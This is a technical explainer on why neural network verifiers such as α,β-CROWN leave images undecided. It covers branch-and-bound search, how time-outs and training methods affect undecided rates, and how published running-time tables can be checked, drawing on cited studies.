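The undecided rate is a poor score for a network because it can be low even when most images fail. When Liao and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 ResNet, 0% of the images were undecided and only 25% were verified. Tjeng and colleagues had earlier tested what appears to be the same network, with the same number of ReLUs and the same ε, on a larger set of images. They put its true robust accuracy between 22.40% and 22.71%, which means that they decided almost all of the images and most failed.

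A network with a higher undecided rate can still be more robust. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, Adv-MLP-B has no undecided images, so its robust accuracy is exactly 90.26%. Adv-CNN-A has 3% of images undecided, but even if all of them had adversarial examples, its robust accuracy would be 92.79%.

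## Why a verifier reaches no verdict

An image can stay undecided because the proof search is too large to finish before the time-out, or because the verifier stops for another reason, such as loose bounds, full memory or an unsupported layer. More time helps only in the first case, and even then it may help very little, because the search can double in size with every further split.

### Branch and bound on a small tree

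Most leading verifiers use branch and bound. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, describe it for ReLU networks as a loop:

1. Bound: compute a lower bound on the right class's lead over its rivals across the whole ε-ball. If the bound is positive, the image is verified.
2. Choose an unstable ReLU.
3. Split the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The unit is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation.
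4. Bound the lead again in each case.
5. Discard every case with a positive bound, and return to step 2 with the others.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* describes three ways the loop can end. If no cases remain, the image is verified. If one of the cases yields a real counterexample, the image is falsified. Otherwise the time runs out. With unlimited time, the loop would always verify or falsify the image, because once every unstable ReLU in a case has been split, the case contains only linear units and its lowest lead can be computed exactly. If that lead is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

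The small network that computes max(x₁, x₂) and compares it with a constant score of 1.8 needed one split at ε = 1. At ε = 1.5 it needs two. The figures below are upper bounds on the score of the wrong class, so a case can go once its bound is below 1.8:

- All inputs: bound 3, so split on the first ReLU.
  - x₁ < x₂: bound 1.5, discard.
  - x₁ ≥ x₂: bound 2.25, so split on the second ReLU.
    - x₂ ≥ 0: bound 1.5, discard.
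    - x₂ < 0: bound 1.5, discard.

Three unstable ReLUs allow 2³ = 8 combinations of on and off, but this search ends with three cases. It discards the case x₁ < x₂ without splitting the other two units. In the remaining case, one split settles both units, because their inputs, x₂ and −x₂, always have opposite signs. At ε = 2 the last two bounds would be 2, and the input (2, 0) gives the wrong class a score of 2, so the search would end with a counterexample.

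Pruning, or discarding cases early, makes the method practical. If the search cannot discard any case until it has split k units, it faces up to 2ᵏ cases, which is about a thousand for k = 10, a million for k = 20 and a billion for k = 30. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) reports that the worst case for an exact method grows like 2ᵁ, where U is the number of unstable ReLUs. Making ten of them stable would therefore divide the worst case by 1,024.

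Liao and colleagues point out that the number of cases a verifier can process grows only in proportion to the time-out. Raising the limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds allows 200 times as many cases. Without pruning, each level of the tree doubles the number of cases, so this is enough for fewer than eight more levels.

### Why size is a poor guide

A larger network can have fewer undecided images than a smaller one. The MNIST network 5×100, with 500 ReLUs, had 57% of its images undecided after 10 seconds, while α,β-CROWN settled every image on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with 107,496 ReLUs in an average of 2 seconds.

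Tjeng and colleagues looked for better predictors. Their MILP solver also searches a tree of cases, and they recorded how many cases it explored for each image. The table covers five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 and a CIFAR-10 ResNet at ε = 8/255. "Classes ruled out" is the average number of classes that the initial bounds alone were enough to exclude from having the highest score.

| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Classes ruled out | Mean time (s) | Cases explored, median | Cases explored, 95th percentile |
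|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-CNN-A | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Adv-CNN-A | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 | 0 | 3,529 |
| LP-CNN-B | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Adv-MLP-B | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.69 | 0 | 3 |
| SDP-MLP-A | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 312.43 | 39 | 21,689 |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.23 | 0 | 3 |

Adv-CNN-A takes 39 times as long to verify as LP-CNN-A. The two networks have the same architecture, so size cannot explain the difference. However, Adv-CNN-A has 4.5 times as many possibly unstable ReLUs, and the bounds rule out fewer than half as many classes for it as for LP-CNN-A.

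Computing the bounds takes longer for larger networks. On LP-CNN-A, this step took 3.44 of the total 3.52 seconds, and the search took 0.08. This probably explains why LP-CNN-B, which has ten times as many ReLUs, averages 46 seconds even though at least 95% of its images need no search.

The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide to solving time than network size, but it is not enough on its own. The ResNet has six times as many as SDP-MLP-A, yet takes a twentieth of the time. Its average may be lower partly because it misclassifies 73% of its test images, and those need no proof. On SDP-MLP-A, the initial bounds rule out no classes, so the search starts from a much worse position. Its 298 unstable units allow more than 10⁸⁹ combinations, and the solver never explored more than 29,887 cases for any one image. Pruning let the solver settle most images within that number of cases, but 16.45%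 reached the 1,200-second limit.

The averages also don't show how unevenly the work is spread across images. On Adv-CNN-A, the solver needed no search for at least half of the images, but it explored more than 20,000 cases for one in a hundred. The undecided rate depends on the hardest images, so a network can be easy to verify on a typical image and still have a substantial undecided rate.

Troxell and colleagues tested several possible sources of difficulty separately, using problems built to be robust. In one family, the first layers map the entire ε-ball to a single point, so everything after them is constant, however large the rest of the network is. All four verifiers that could process these networks solved every problem, in under 6 seconds on average. Another family pairs up ReLUs so that each is unstable but at least one of the two is always on. A relaxation that treats the units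 separately does not capture this connection. With the same 600-second limit, PyRAT solved all 14 problems in this family, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2, so the difficulty of an image also depends on the verifier.

They also measured how many input coordinates the correct class's lead effectively depends on. When this number was small, the share of unstable units had little effect on the time-out rate, plausibly because a few splits can then isolate the inputs that matter. Loose bounds could cause time-outs even on problems where the other measures were close to zero.

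### How training affects verification

Adversarial training, used for the "Adv" networks in the table, relies on an attack that may miss the worst perturbation, so it minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss (the training error under the most harmful perturbation). Certified training, used for the "LP" and "SDP" networks, minimises an upper bound on that loss, computed with a relaxation like those used in verifiers. The network thus learns weights for which the relaxation is tight, which makes its robustness easier to prove later.

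A third approach, ReLU-stability training, penalises units whose lower and upper bounds have opposite signs. This is meant to directly reduce the number of cases the search may have to consider.

A verification-agnostic network is one that was not trained to be easy to verify. Adversarially trained networks can still qualify, because adversarial training aims at robustness rather than ease of proof. Liao and colleagues argue that verifiers need to handle verification-agnostic networks because retraining is often impossible, for example when the engineer has no access to the training data. Six of their seven networks are verification-agnostic, and the exception is the ResNet. Training for easy verification can reduce accuracy, and the ResNet classifies only 29% of their images correctly.

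The benefit can be limited to the radius used in training. Tjeng and colleagues counted the possibly unstable ReLUs of LP-CNN-A, which was trained for ε = 0.1, at a range of radii. The number rose sharply just past 0.102, so the undecided rate at the training radius may be a poor guide to the rate at a slightly larger radius. They saw no such jump in the two other networks they examined.

Changing the weights after training can also help. Many weights in SDP-MLP-A were close to zero, so Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and rescaled the rest. The last column is the share of images for which they had found adversarial examples.

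| Weights set to zero (hidden layer, output layer) | Test error | Timed out | Falsified or misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.18% | 16.45% | 14.36% |
| 50%, 25% | 4.22% | 10.65% | 14.60% |
| 80%, 25% | 4.22% | 3.23% | 15.03% |
| 90%, 25% | 4.93% | 0.79% | 17.97% |

Removing 80% of the hidden layer's weights cut the time-outs by four fifths with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing 90% nearly eliminated them but made the network less robust. Its verified accuracy was 81.24%, slightly below the 81.74% of the network with 80% removed, even though its undecided rate was much lower.

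More recently, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) build stability into training in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. They add a term to the training loss that rewards units for behaving the same way on an image and on a perturbed copy. For each training image, an attack looks for the copy on which the units' behaviour differs most. Unlike ReLU-stability training, the method does not compute bounds for every unit.

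They trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 using this method, ReLU-stability training and two standard forms of adversarial training, TRADES and Madry. They then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 120 seconds on each of 1,000 test images. They do not list the time-outs, but subtracting the verified share from the accuracy under a PGD attack gives an estimate of the undecided rate. The figures below are for their largest MNIST network, which has about 1.9 million parameters.

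| Training | Stable units at ε = 0.2 | Undecided at ε = 0.1 | Undecided at ε = 0.2 | Undecided at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 17.2% | 3.5% | 93.8% | 92.2% |
| Madry | 10.0% | 9.8% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| ReLU stability | 4.3% | 12.2% | 94.5% | 91.6% |
| Behaviour consistency | 68.7% | 1.3% | 49.7% | 91.9% |

The reported running times fit these estimates. At ε = 0.2, the new method raised the verified share to 46.3%, while none of the others exceeded 2.3%. All four networks had between 95.5% and 96.1% accuracy under attack, so almost all of the difference comes from how many images the verifier could prove robust. Combining the new method with ReLU-stability training raised the verified share to 88.5% and left about 7% of images undecided, but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

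At ε = 0.3, however, α,β-CROWN verified no images for any of the four. The new method still kept 52.5% of the units stable, compared with at most 0.1% for the others, but the remaining units were enough to make every search time out. Stable units greatly shrink the search tree, but this doesn't visibly lower the undecided rate until the verifier can finish searching the tree within the time limit. On the two smaller MNIST networks, the gains at ε = 0.2 were more modest because α,β-CROWN could already verify most images with the other methods.

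### Images close to the edge of robustness

Within one network, the hardest images tend to be those whose distance to the nearest adversarial example is close to ε. In the small network above, that distance is 1.8. The triangle relaxation proves robustness without any split for ε below 0.9, with one split for ε between 0.9 and 1.2, and with two for ε between 1.2 and 1.8. As ε approaches the distance to the nearest adversarial example, the right class's smallest lead in the ε-ball shrinks towards zero, so the bounds have to be almost exact, which takes more splits.

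If the nearest adversarial example is just inside the ball instead, the image is not robust, so no sound verifier can prove that it is. An attack could still decide the image by finding an adversarial example, but PGD often misses examples that are almost ε away, probably because fewer starting points lead to them, as Tjeng and colleagues suggest. An image can therefore be undecided whether its nearest adversarial example is just inside or just outside the ball.

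Troxell and colleagues built 31 problems of this type. They used a MILP solver to compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, and set ε slightly below it. Although the networks were small enough to solve exactly, the five verifiers each solved only 19 to 27 of the 31 problems. Some failures were wrong answers rather than time-outs. With ε at 99.9% of the exact distance, several verifiers reported counterexamples that do not exist, mostly because of numerical tolerances.

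Rounding can make the verdict doubtful this close to the edge. Under a new rule described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a counterexample that meets the output condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earns full points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

A verifier tends to reach no verdict more often when the condition it is checking is close to the point where it would switch between true and false, but other factors can outweigh this. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested this tendency in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, using NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of C programs that implement neural networks or parts of them. In one category, the verifier ESBMC solved 16 of 108 programs, but only one of the 36 whose safety conditions were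 closest to that point. The researchers expected the same pattern in another category but did not find it, though ESBMC solved only 6 of those 96 programs, too few to say much.

### Causes that more time cannot cure

An incomplete method can finish early without a verdict. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, is a deliberately minimal verifier that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. If the final bounds are too loose, it returns "unknown", and extra time makes no difference because the program has nothing left to run.

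A verifier can run out of memory before it reaches the time-out, because a branch-and-bound search has to store the cases it has not yet settled. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports experiments with a memory limit of 20 GB and a time limit of one or two hours. In the 2026 competition, entrants could choose a machine with a 16 GB or 24 GB graphics card, or one with 256 GB of ordinary memory and no graphics card. A verifier that runs out of memory on one machine may therefore reach a verdict on another with the same time-out.

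Some verifiers cannot process certain networks. Among the 2026 entrants, Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and Agate could not handle operations whose output size depends on the input. Of the 225 robust problems that Troxell and colleagues built, 98 used structures that the verifier nnenum does not support. Counting these 98 as time-outs would wrongly suggest that nnenum was too slow to solve them.

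Software faults are another cause. Ladner and colleagues report that a late bug in Agate made its counterexamples invalid. Such a bug can leave an image undecided even when the search has found a counterexample.

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 gives an idea of how common such causes can be. It tests software-level verification, which analyses a network's C code, including its rounding errors, instead of an idealised mathematical model. Its 912 programs range from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them, with limits of 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, gave a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict for the other 86%.

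More than half of the inconclusive verdicts came near the 900-second limit, but almost a third came in the first seconds. In many of the early cases, the tool effectively rejected a program with features it did not support. For example, 2LS returned "unknown" for 894 of the 912 programs, apparently because of a check for unsupported mathematical functions, judging by its logs. These shares don't carry over to image classifiers and dedicated robustness verifiers, where the code and limits are different.

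Adding up the outcomes for all eight tools gives the recorded reasons:

| Recorded reason | Runs | Share of inconclusive runs |
|---|---|---|
| time-out | 2,704 | 43% |
| "unknown" | 1,361 | 22% |
| error | 1,154 | 18% |
| out of memory | 1,059 | 17% |

The labels are not fully reliable. The verifier CBMC returns an error code when it times out, so the table records no time-outs for it, and some of the errors listed are time-outs. Telling the two apart requires running times.

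Fixing one cause of missing verdicts can also expose another. Manino and colleagues supplied the missing mathematical functions as ordinary C code and ran the tools again. With one of the two function libraries they tried, the verifier CPAChecker's errors fell from 318 to 193, but its time-outs rose from 292 to 392. It gained only 9 correct verdicts, along with 17 wrong ones.

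## How the time-out changes the undecided rate

To measure how much a longer time-out helps, we can treat the undecided rate as a function of the limit. Let tᵢ be the time at which the run on image i reaches a verdict, with tᵢ = ∞ if it never does. For a test set of N images, the undecided rate at limit T is

u(T) = (number of correctly classified images with tᵢ > T) / N.

The undecided rate u(T) is the share of images that are neither misclassified nor decided by time T. When the time-out rises from 30 to 2,000 seconds, images decided between those two times no longer count as undecided, and no other images become undecided. So u(T) cannot rise as T grows.

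The argument assumes that the longer run repeats the shorter one exactly and then continues, which is not true of some verifiers. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran α,β-CROWN on two MNIST networks with a setting that allots the first 40% of the time budget to tightening bounds with a MILP solver. This stage took up to 240 seconds under their 600-second limit and would take up to 24 under a 60-second limit, so the 60-second run is not the same as the first minute of the 600-second run. An attack with random starting points or a busy machine can also change the result for images whose solving time is close to the limit.

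Even if u(T) never rises, it may level off well above zero. An incomplete method can't decide some images however long it runs, and even for a complete verifier, tᵢ can be finite but far longer than any practical time-out. The verifier of Zhou and colleagues also returns "unknown" if even one case is still open at the time-out, so partial progress on an image doesn't count.

For one image on the MNIST network 6×500, Liao and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness beyond ε = 0.0467 within 10,000 seconds, although an attack succeeds only at about 0.11. More memory may not help much either. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) found that the verifier nnenum often ran out of memory on MNIST networks. When they gave it more memory, it solved few additional problems and mostly timed out instead.

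### Seven networks at three limits

Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 images per network with time limits of 10, 30 and 2,000 seconds. They used the same set of falsified images at all three limits, so every drop in the undecided rate comes from new proofs. The last three columns give the mean running time per image.

| Network | u(10) | u(30) | u(2,000) | Mean at 10 s | Mean at 30 s | Mean at 2,000 s |
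|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 57% | 55% | 50% | 6.9 s | 18.9 s | 1,026 s |
| MNIST 5×200 | 50% | 47% | 46% | 6.5 s | 17 s | 930 s |
| MNIST 8×100 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 7.2 s | 20 s | 1,163 s |
| MNIST 8×200 | 56% | 55% | 54% | 6.8 s | 18 s | 1,083 s |
| MNIST 6×500 | 53% | 51% | 50% | 6.4 s | 16 s | 1,002 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 28% | 22% | 20% | 4.3 s | 8.7 s | 373 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |

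No ResNet images are undecided after 10 seconds. On the other six networks together, 307 of 600 images are undecided at 10 seconds, 288 at 30 seconds and 278 at 2,000 seconds. Raising the limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds therefore decides only 10 more images, none of them on 8×100. Liao and colleagues put the "sweet spot" for α,β-CROWN at around 30 seconds.

A change of one or two images on a single network could easily be chance, but the curve is nearly flat after 30 seconds on all six. Hybrid MILP, the researchers' second method, can decide some of the remaining images, and leaves only 8% to 15% undecided on these networks.

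Other experiments show that most verdicts come early. Kaulen, König and Hoos tested three verifiers on the Marabou benchmark, a set of 500 problems on a small CIFAR-10 network. Each verifier solved 176 to 193 problems within 600 seconds, but only 11 to 15 of those after the first 10 seconds. For α,β-CROWN, the undecided rate fell from about 64% at 10 seconds to 61% at 600.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, gave α,β-CROWN 450 seconds for each of 200 problems on CNN-B-Adv. The verifier solved 93 of them with its standard way of choosing splits, in an average of 10.23 seconds. Those 93 runs took about 950 seconds in total, so at most nine could have lasted 100 seconds or more. Cutting the limit from 450 to 100 seconds would therefore have left at most nine more problems undecided.

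Not every curve flattens this early. In the software verification experiments of Manino and colleagues, the correct verdicts were spread more evenly over the full 900 seconds, so a lower time limit would have lost a larger share of them.

### A simple model of the flat curve

The doubling of the search tree with each level suggests a simple model, which is an illustration and not a description of any real verifier. If a verifier processes r cases per second, an image that needs k levels of splits takes about 2ᵏ/r seconds. Within a limit of T seconds, the verifier can finish trees with up to

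k = log₂(rT)

levels. Raising the limit from T₁ to T₂ adds log₂(T₂/T₁) levels, whatever the value of r. Going from 10 to 2,000 seconds adds log₂(200), or about 7.6 levels. A computer twice as fast adds one.

In this model, the undecided rate falls steeply only if many images need just a few more levels than the verifier can already search. On 5×100, the verifier decided seven more images by searching 7.6 more levels, slightly less than one image per level. At that rate, deciding another ten images would take about 11 more levels and a time-out of roughly 45 days per image.

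The model leaves out pruning. If pruning means that each level multiplies the number of open cases by 1.5 instead of 2, then 200 times as much time lets the verifier search 13 more levels. With a factor of 1.2, it can search 29 more. If the factor drops below 1 and stays there, eventually no open cases remain and the verifier reaches a verdict, as it does on easy images. Doubling is therefore the pessimistic case, and it fits best when the bounds are too loose to discard many cases.

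The model also assumes a constant processing rate, as Liao and colleagues do. Kaulen, König and Hoos suspect that this assumption fails for the verifier Oval, which seemed to take much longer for each batch of cases late in a run. They saw no such slowdown in α,β-CROWN. If the rate falls over time, extra seconds add even fewer levels than the model predicts.

Splits deeper in the tree can also improve the bounds less than earlier ones, which *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes as "diminishing returns" from branching. Its verifier, BaDNB, uses a running average of the improvement per split to determine when to put more computation into bounding each case.

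The bounds also tighten slowly before the solver reaches a verdict. Liao and colleagues stopped a full, exact MILP at different times and measured the width of its bounds on a late layer of a small MNIST network. The width was 3.35 after 21 seconds, 3.11 after 107 seconds and 2.74 after 606 seconds. Running the solver nearly 29 times as long narrowed the bounds by 18%. An image whose proof needs much tighter bounds than these would stay undecided at all three time limits.

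### The price of an extra verdict

If m(T) is the mean running time per image at limit T, the average price of each extra verdict is

N × [m(T₂) − m(T₁)] / (number of images newly decided).

On the 5×100 network, raising the time-out from 30 to 2,000 seconds increases the mean time per image from 18.9 to 1,026 seconds. Over 100 images, this adds about 100,700 seconds and decides five more, so each extra verdict takes about 20,000 seconds, or five and a half hours. The table gives the same calculation for all six hard networks.

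| Network | New verdicts, 10 to 30 s | Price of each | New verdicts, 30 to 2,000 s | Price of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 2 | 600 s | 5 | 20,100 s |
| 5×200 | 3 | 350 s | 1 | 91,300 s |
| 8×100 | 5 | 260 s | 0 | none reached |
| 8×200 | 1 | 1,120 s | 1 | 106,500 s |
| 6×500 | 2 | 480 s | 1 | 98,600 s |
| CNN-B-Adv | 6 | 70 s | 2 | 18,200 s |
| All six | 19 | 320 s | 10 | 54,800 s |

The second step used about 170 times as much time per verdict as the first. On 8×100, it used 114,300 seconds without producing a verdict.

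Most of this time goes to images that stay undecided. On 5×100, fifty images were still undecided at 2,000 seconds. If each of them used the full limit, they account for 98,500 of the 100,700 extra seconds. That leaves about 2,200 seconds for the five images that were decided, which puts their average decision time at roughly 470 seconds. The total time is high because there is no way to know in advance which five images will be decided, so the verifier has to keep working on all 55, and not because the five proofs were especially long.

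The same imbalance appears on a larger scale in experiments by Kaulen, König and Hoos, who ran α,β-CROWN on 7,519 problems from eleven benchmarks. The verifier left 1,734 problems (23%) undecided after 600 seconds. At 600 seconds each, the undecided runs would take 289 of the 326 GPU-hours used (89%).

They then trained a classifier on other problems from the same benchmark to predict which runs would time out. Every 10 seconds, it checked measurements such as the number of open cases and the current bounds. If it put the probability of a time-out above 99%, it stopped the run and recorded the result as unknown. Across all verifiers and benchmarks, this cut the total running time by 64% on average and lost few verdicts.

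For α,β-CROWN on the Marabou benchmark, stopping early saved 95% of the time and lost one of 193 verdicts. On 5×100, it saved 30% and lost none. The smaller saving makes sense because 5×100 was one of the two networks on which α,β-CROWN first spent up to 240 seconds on MILP bounds, so a run could look unpromising for a while and still succeed. Lowering the classifier's confidence threshold from 99% to 50% raised the saving on 5×100 to 52% but lost 28 of 868 verdicts.

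### Checking reported running times

The undecided rate also sets a minimum for the mean running time. If every undecided run uses its full limit, those runs alone take u(T) × N × T seconds, so

m(T) ≥ u(T) × T.

This minimum is a quick check for mistakes in published tables. For the 8×100 network with a 2,000-second time-out, the mean must be at least 0.58 × 2,000 = 1,160 seconds. Liao and colleagues give it as 930 seconds in one table and 1,163 in another, and only the second is possible. The first table also lists 930 seconds for the 5×200 network, where the minimum is 920, so the 8×100 figure may be a copying error.

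A more exact check uses two limits. Between T₁ and T₂, each image still running adds one second of work per second. If only undecided images are still running, then

u(T₂) ≤ [m(T₂) − m(T₁)] / (T₂ − T₁) ≤ u(T₁).

The middle term is the average undecided rate between the two limits. For 8×100, the rate is 58% at both 30 and 2,000 seconds, so the mean must grow by 0.58 × 1,970, or about 1,143 seconds. Adding this to the mean of 20 seconds at the lower limit gives 1,163 seconds, which matches the second table. The other four MNIST networks also pass this check between 30 and 2,000 seconds.

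The reported mean time for CNN-B-Adv, 373 seconds, is too low for every undecided run to have lasted the full 2,000 seconds. Twenty of the 100 images were undecided, and 20 full runs would take 40,000 seconds, but all 100 images together took only 37,300. A run that ends early saves at most 2,000 seconds, so at least two of the undecided runs must have stopped before the limit, unless the researchers timed them differently. Running out of memory is one possible cause.

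The verifier MN-BaB has a larger shortfall on the 6×500 network, where it leaves 55% of images undecided with a time-out of 2,000 seconds. If every undecided run had lasted the full 2,000 seconds, the mean time over all images would be at least 1,100 seconds, but the reported mean is 1,036. At least four of those runs must therefore have ended early.

The mean running time can also be higher than the undecided rate explains. On 5×100, nnenum leaves 44% of images undecided at 2,000 seconds, with a mean running time of 1,046 seconds. At 10,000 seconds it leaves 41% undecided, with a mean of 4,995. The increase implies that an average of 49% of the images were still running between the two limits, although at most 44% were undecided. The extra time probably comes from some of the nine images that α,β-CROWN had already falsified. These don't count as undecided, but nnenum keeps working on them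 if it can't find the adversarial examples itself.

### How the limit changes a comparison

A verifier that spends longer choosing each split may be slower on easy problems and faster on hard ones. Davis and colleagues tested lookahead branching, which simulates several possible splits, two levels deep, before choosing one. Compared with the standard method in the verifier Marabou, lookahead increased the time on an easy problem from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds and reduced the time on a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

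How the two methods compare on these two problems would depend on the time limit. With a limit of 1 second, the standard method would solve one problem and lookahead neither. At 10 seconds, each method would solve one. At 100 seconds, lookahead would solve both and the standard method one, and at 1,000 seconds both methods would solve both.

Liao and colleagues' comparison of α,β-CROWN with MN-BaB shows how much this can affect undecided rates. Both verifiers use branch and bound, but MN-BaB's relaxations can cover several ReLUs together.

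| Network | Limit | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 30 s | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| 5×100 | 2,000 s | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 6×500 | 30 s | 51% | 58% | 7 points |
| 6×500 | 2,000 s | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| CNN-B-Adv | 30 s | 22% | 43% | 21 points |
| CNN-B-Adv | 2,000 s | 20% | 24% | 4 points |

On CNN-B-Adv, MN-BaB leaves almost twice as many images undecided as α,β-CROWN at 30 seconds, but only a fifth more at 2,000 seconds. Liao and colleagues suggest that 30 seconds is probably too short for MN-BaB on a network this size. The longer limit gave MN-BaB 19 more verdicts. It took about 3,000 extra seconds for each additional verdict, a sixth of the time α,β-CROWN needed on the same network.

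Changing the time-out can completely reverse the order of verifiers by undecided rate. Kaulen, König and Hoos ran three verifiers on Conv Big, a convolutional MNIST network that classifies 929 of the first 1,000 test images correctly. They report how many problems each verifier solved within 600 seconds and how many of those took more than 10 seconds, which is enough to calculate how many were undecided at 10 and at 600 seconds.

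| Verifier | Undecided at 10 s | Undecided at 600 s |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 12 | 11 |
| Oval | 106 | 87 |
| VeriNet | 131 | 61 |

In the table, VeriNet leaves 25 more images undecided than Oval at 10 seconds but 26 fewer at 600 seconds. The slope of u(T) depends on the verifier as well as the network, since α,β-CROWN gained one verdict from the extra time and VeriNet gained 70.

König and colleagues found a similar pattern with a time-out of 3,600 seconds. On 2,500 problems from CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, MN-BaB solved many problems faster than its competitors, but BaDNB solved more overall, 2,332 against 1,639. Part of that gap arose because MN-BaB stopped with errors on some problems. On the MNIST networks, MN-BaB again led early on, but β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN, solved more overall, 2,247 against 2,103.

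A comparison can go further wrong if the two verifiers have different time limits. Liao and colleagues note that nnenum verifies 9% more of the images than α,β-CROWN on 5×100, but nnenum had 10,000 seconds per image and α,β-CROWN had 2,000. With 2,000 seconds each, nnenum leaves 44% of the images undecided and α,β-CROWN leaves 50%, a difference of 6 percentage points. The other 3 points come from nnenum's extra time, and each additional verdict took about 130,000 seconds, or 37 hours.

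nnenum's lead doesn't extend to the larger CNN-B-Adv, where it left 40% of images undecided at 2,000 seconds and α,β-CROWN left 20%. On 5×100, two other exact methods also had a time-out of 10,000 seconds: full MILP left 50% undecided and Marabou left 62%. α,β-CROWN left 50% undecided on the same network with a time-out of 2,000 seconds.

### What to report

The undecided rate at one time limit doesn't show how much a longer limit would reduce it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 5% of TaxiNet batches timed out after 45 seconds, and a ten-minute limit might have settled all of them or none. The rate also depends on the hardware. The researchers ran the TaxiNet queries on a two-core CPU and those for the other three datasets on a machine with a GPU, so 45 seconds probably allowed less computation for TaxiNet.

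A study should therefore give the rate at several widely spaced limits, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds, because u(T) often changes little until the limit is several times longer. It should also give the mean running time at each limit and the number of undecided runs that ended before the limit. With these figures, a reader can work out how much more running time each extra verdict takes and check the tables for errors.

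Better still, a study can publish the whole curve. This usually takes no extra computing, because the verdict times from a single run at the longest limit give u(T) for every shorter limit. But a verifier that schedules its stages according to the limit, as α,β-CROWN did with its MILP stage, needs a separate run for each limit.

Many papers already contain the curve in another form. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* plots the share of problems solved against the time budget, so a higher curve is better. A cactus plot swaps the axes, with the number of problems solved on the horizontal axis and the time limit needed to solve that many on the vertical axis, as *Clip-and-Verify* explains. A long flat stretch at the start means many problems are easy, and a curve that ends further to the right means more problems were solved in total. A steep rise near the end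 means the last increases in the time limit produced few additional verdicts.

A reader can calculate u(T) from a cactus plot by subtracting the number of problems solved at height T from the number of correctly classified images, then dividing by N. If the plot counts only proofs, the reader must also subtract the falsified images. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) has proof-only plots for α,β-CROWN, which leave out the falsified problems because the PGD attack found every counterexample before branch and bound began.

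The same paper also plots the number of problems solved against the number of cases visited. The number of cases depends less on the machine's speed, so results from different computers are easier to compare. It can't replace running time, because one method may spend much longer on each case than another.

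## Lowering the undecided rate by changing the method

Giving α,β-CROWN more than about 30 seconds per image decides few additional images. On the six hard networks of Liao and colleagues, it still leaves 20% to 58% of images undecided at 2,000 seconds. Their own verifier, Hybrid MILP, leaves 8% to 15% undecided. Hybrid MILP first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 seconds per image, or 30 seconds on the two largest networks, to settle the easy images. It then runs partial MILP on the undecided images, solving many small problems instead of a few large ones.

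### Exact for a few ReLUs, relaxed for the rest

Partial MILP starts from the exact encoding used in the hand-worked example. Its four constraints link an unstable ReLU's input z, which lies between l and u, to its output y through a variable a:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The encoding is exact if a must be 0 or 1, and it gives the triangle relaxation if a may take any value from 0 to 1. As a grows, the third constraint loosens and the fourth tightens, so y is largest where the two limits meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l), on the triangle's upper edge. For example, with l = −1, u = 1 and z = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation also allows y = ½ when a = ½.

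A full MILP requires every variable a to be 0 or 1, while a linear program lets each take any value in between. Partial MILP keeps the 0-or-1 requirement for a chosen set of ReLUs and relaxes the rest. Its bounds are still sound, but a counterexample it finds may exist only in the relaxed problem and not in the actual network. The second stage of Hybrid MILP can therefore prove more images robust, but it doesn't falsify any.

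In the hand-worked network with ε = 1, making only the first ReLU exact lowers the bound from 2 to 1.5, which is below the required 1.8. One binary variable is therefore enough to verify the image.

### Bounds for one layer at a time

Liao and colleagues apply this idea to every unit in the network, not just to the class scores. Their algorithm has a parameter K, the number of ReLUs to keep exact:

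1. Start with the allowed range of each pixel.
2. Move to the next layer. For each unit in it, choose the K earlier ReLUs that matter most to that unit's value.
3. Compute the unit's lowest and highest possible values, with those K ReLUs exact and the others relaxed.
4. Add these bounds to the constraints for later layers, and repeat from step 2 until the class scores have bounds.

The units in a layer do not depend on each other, so the verifier can process them in parallel. The first hidden layer needs no MILP because interval arithmetic is already exact there.

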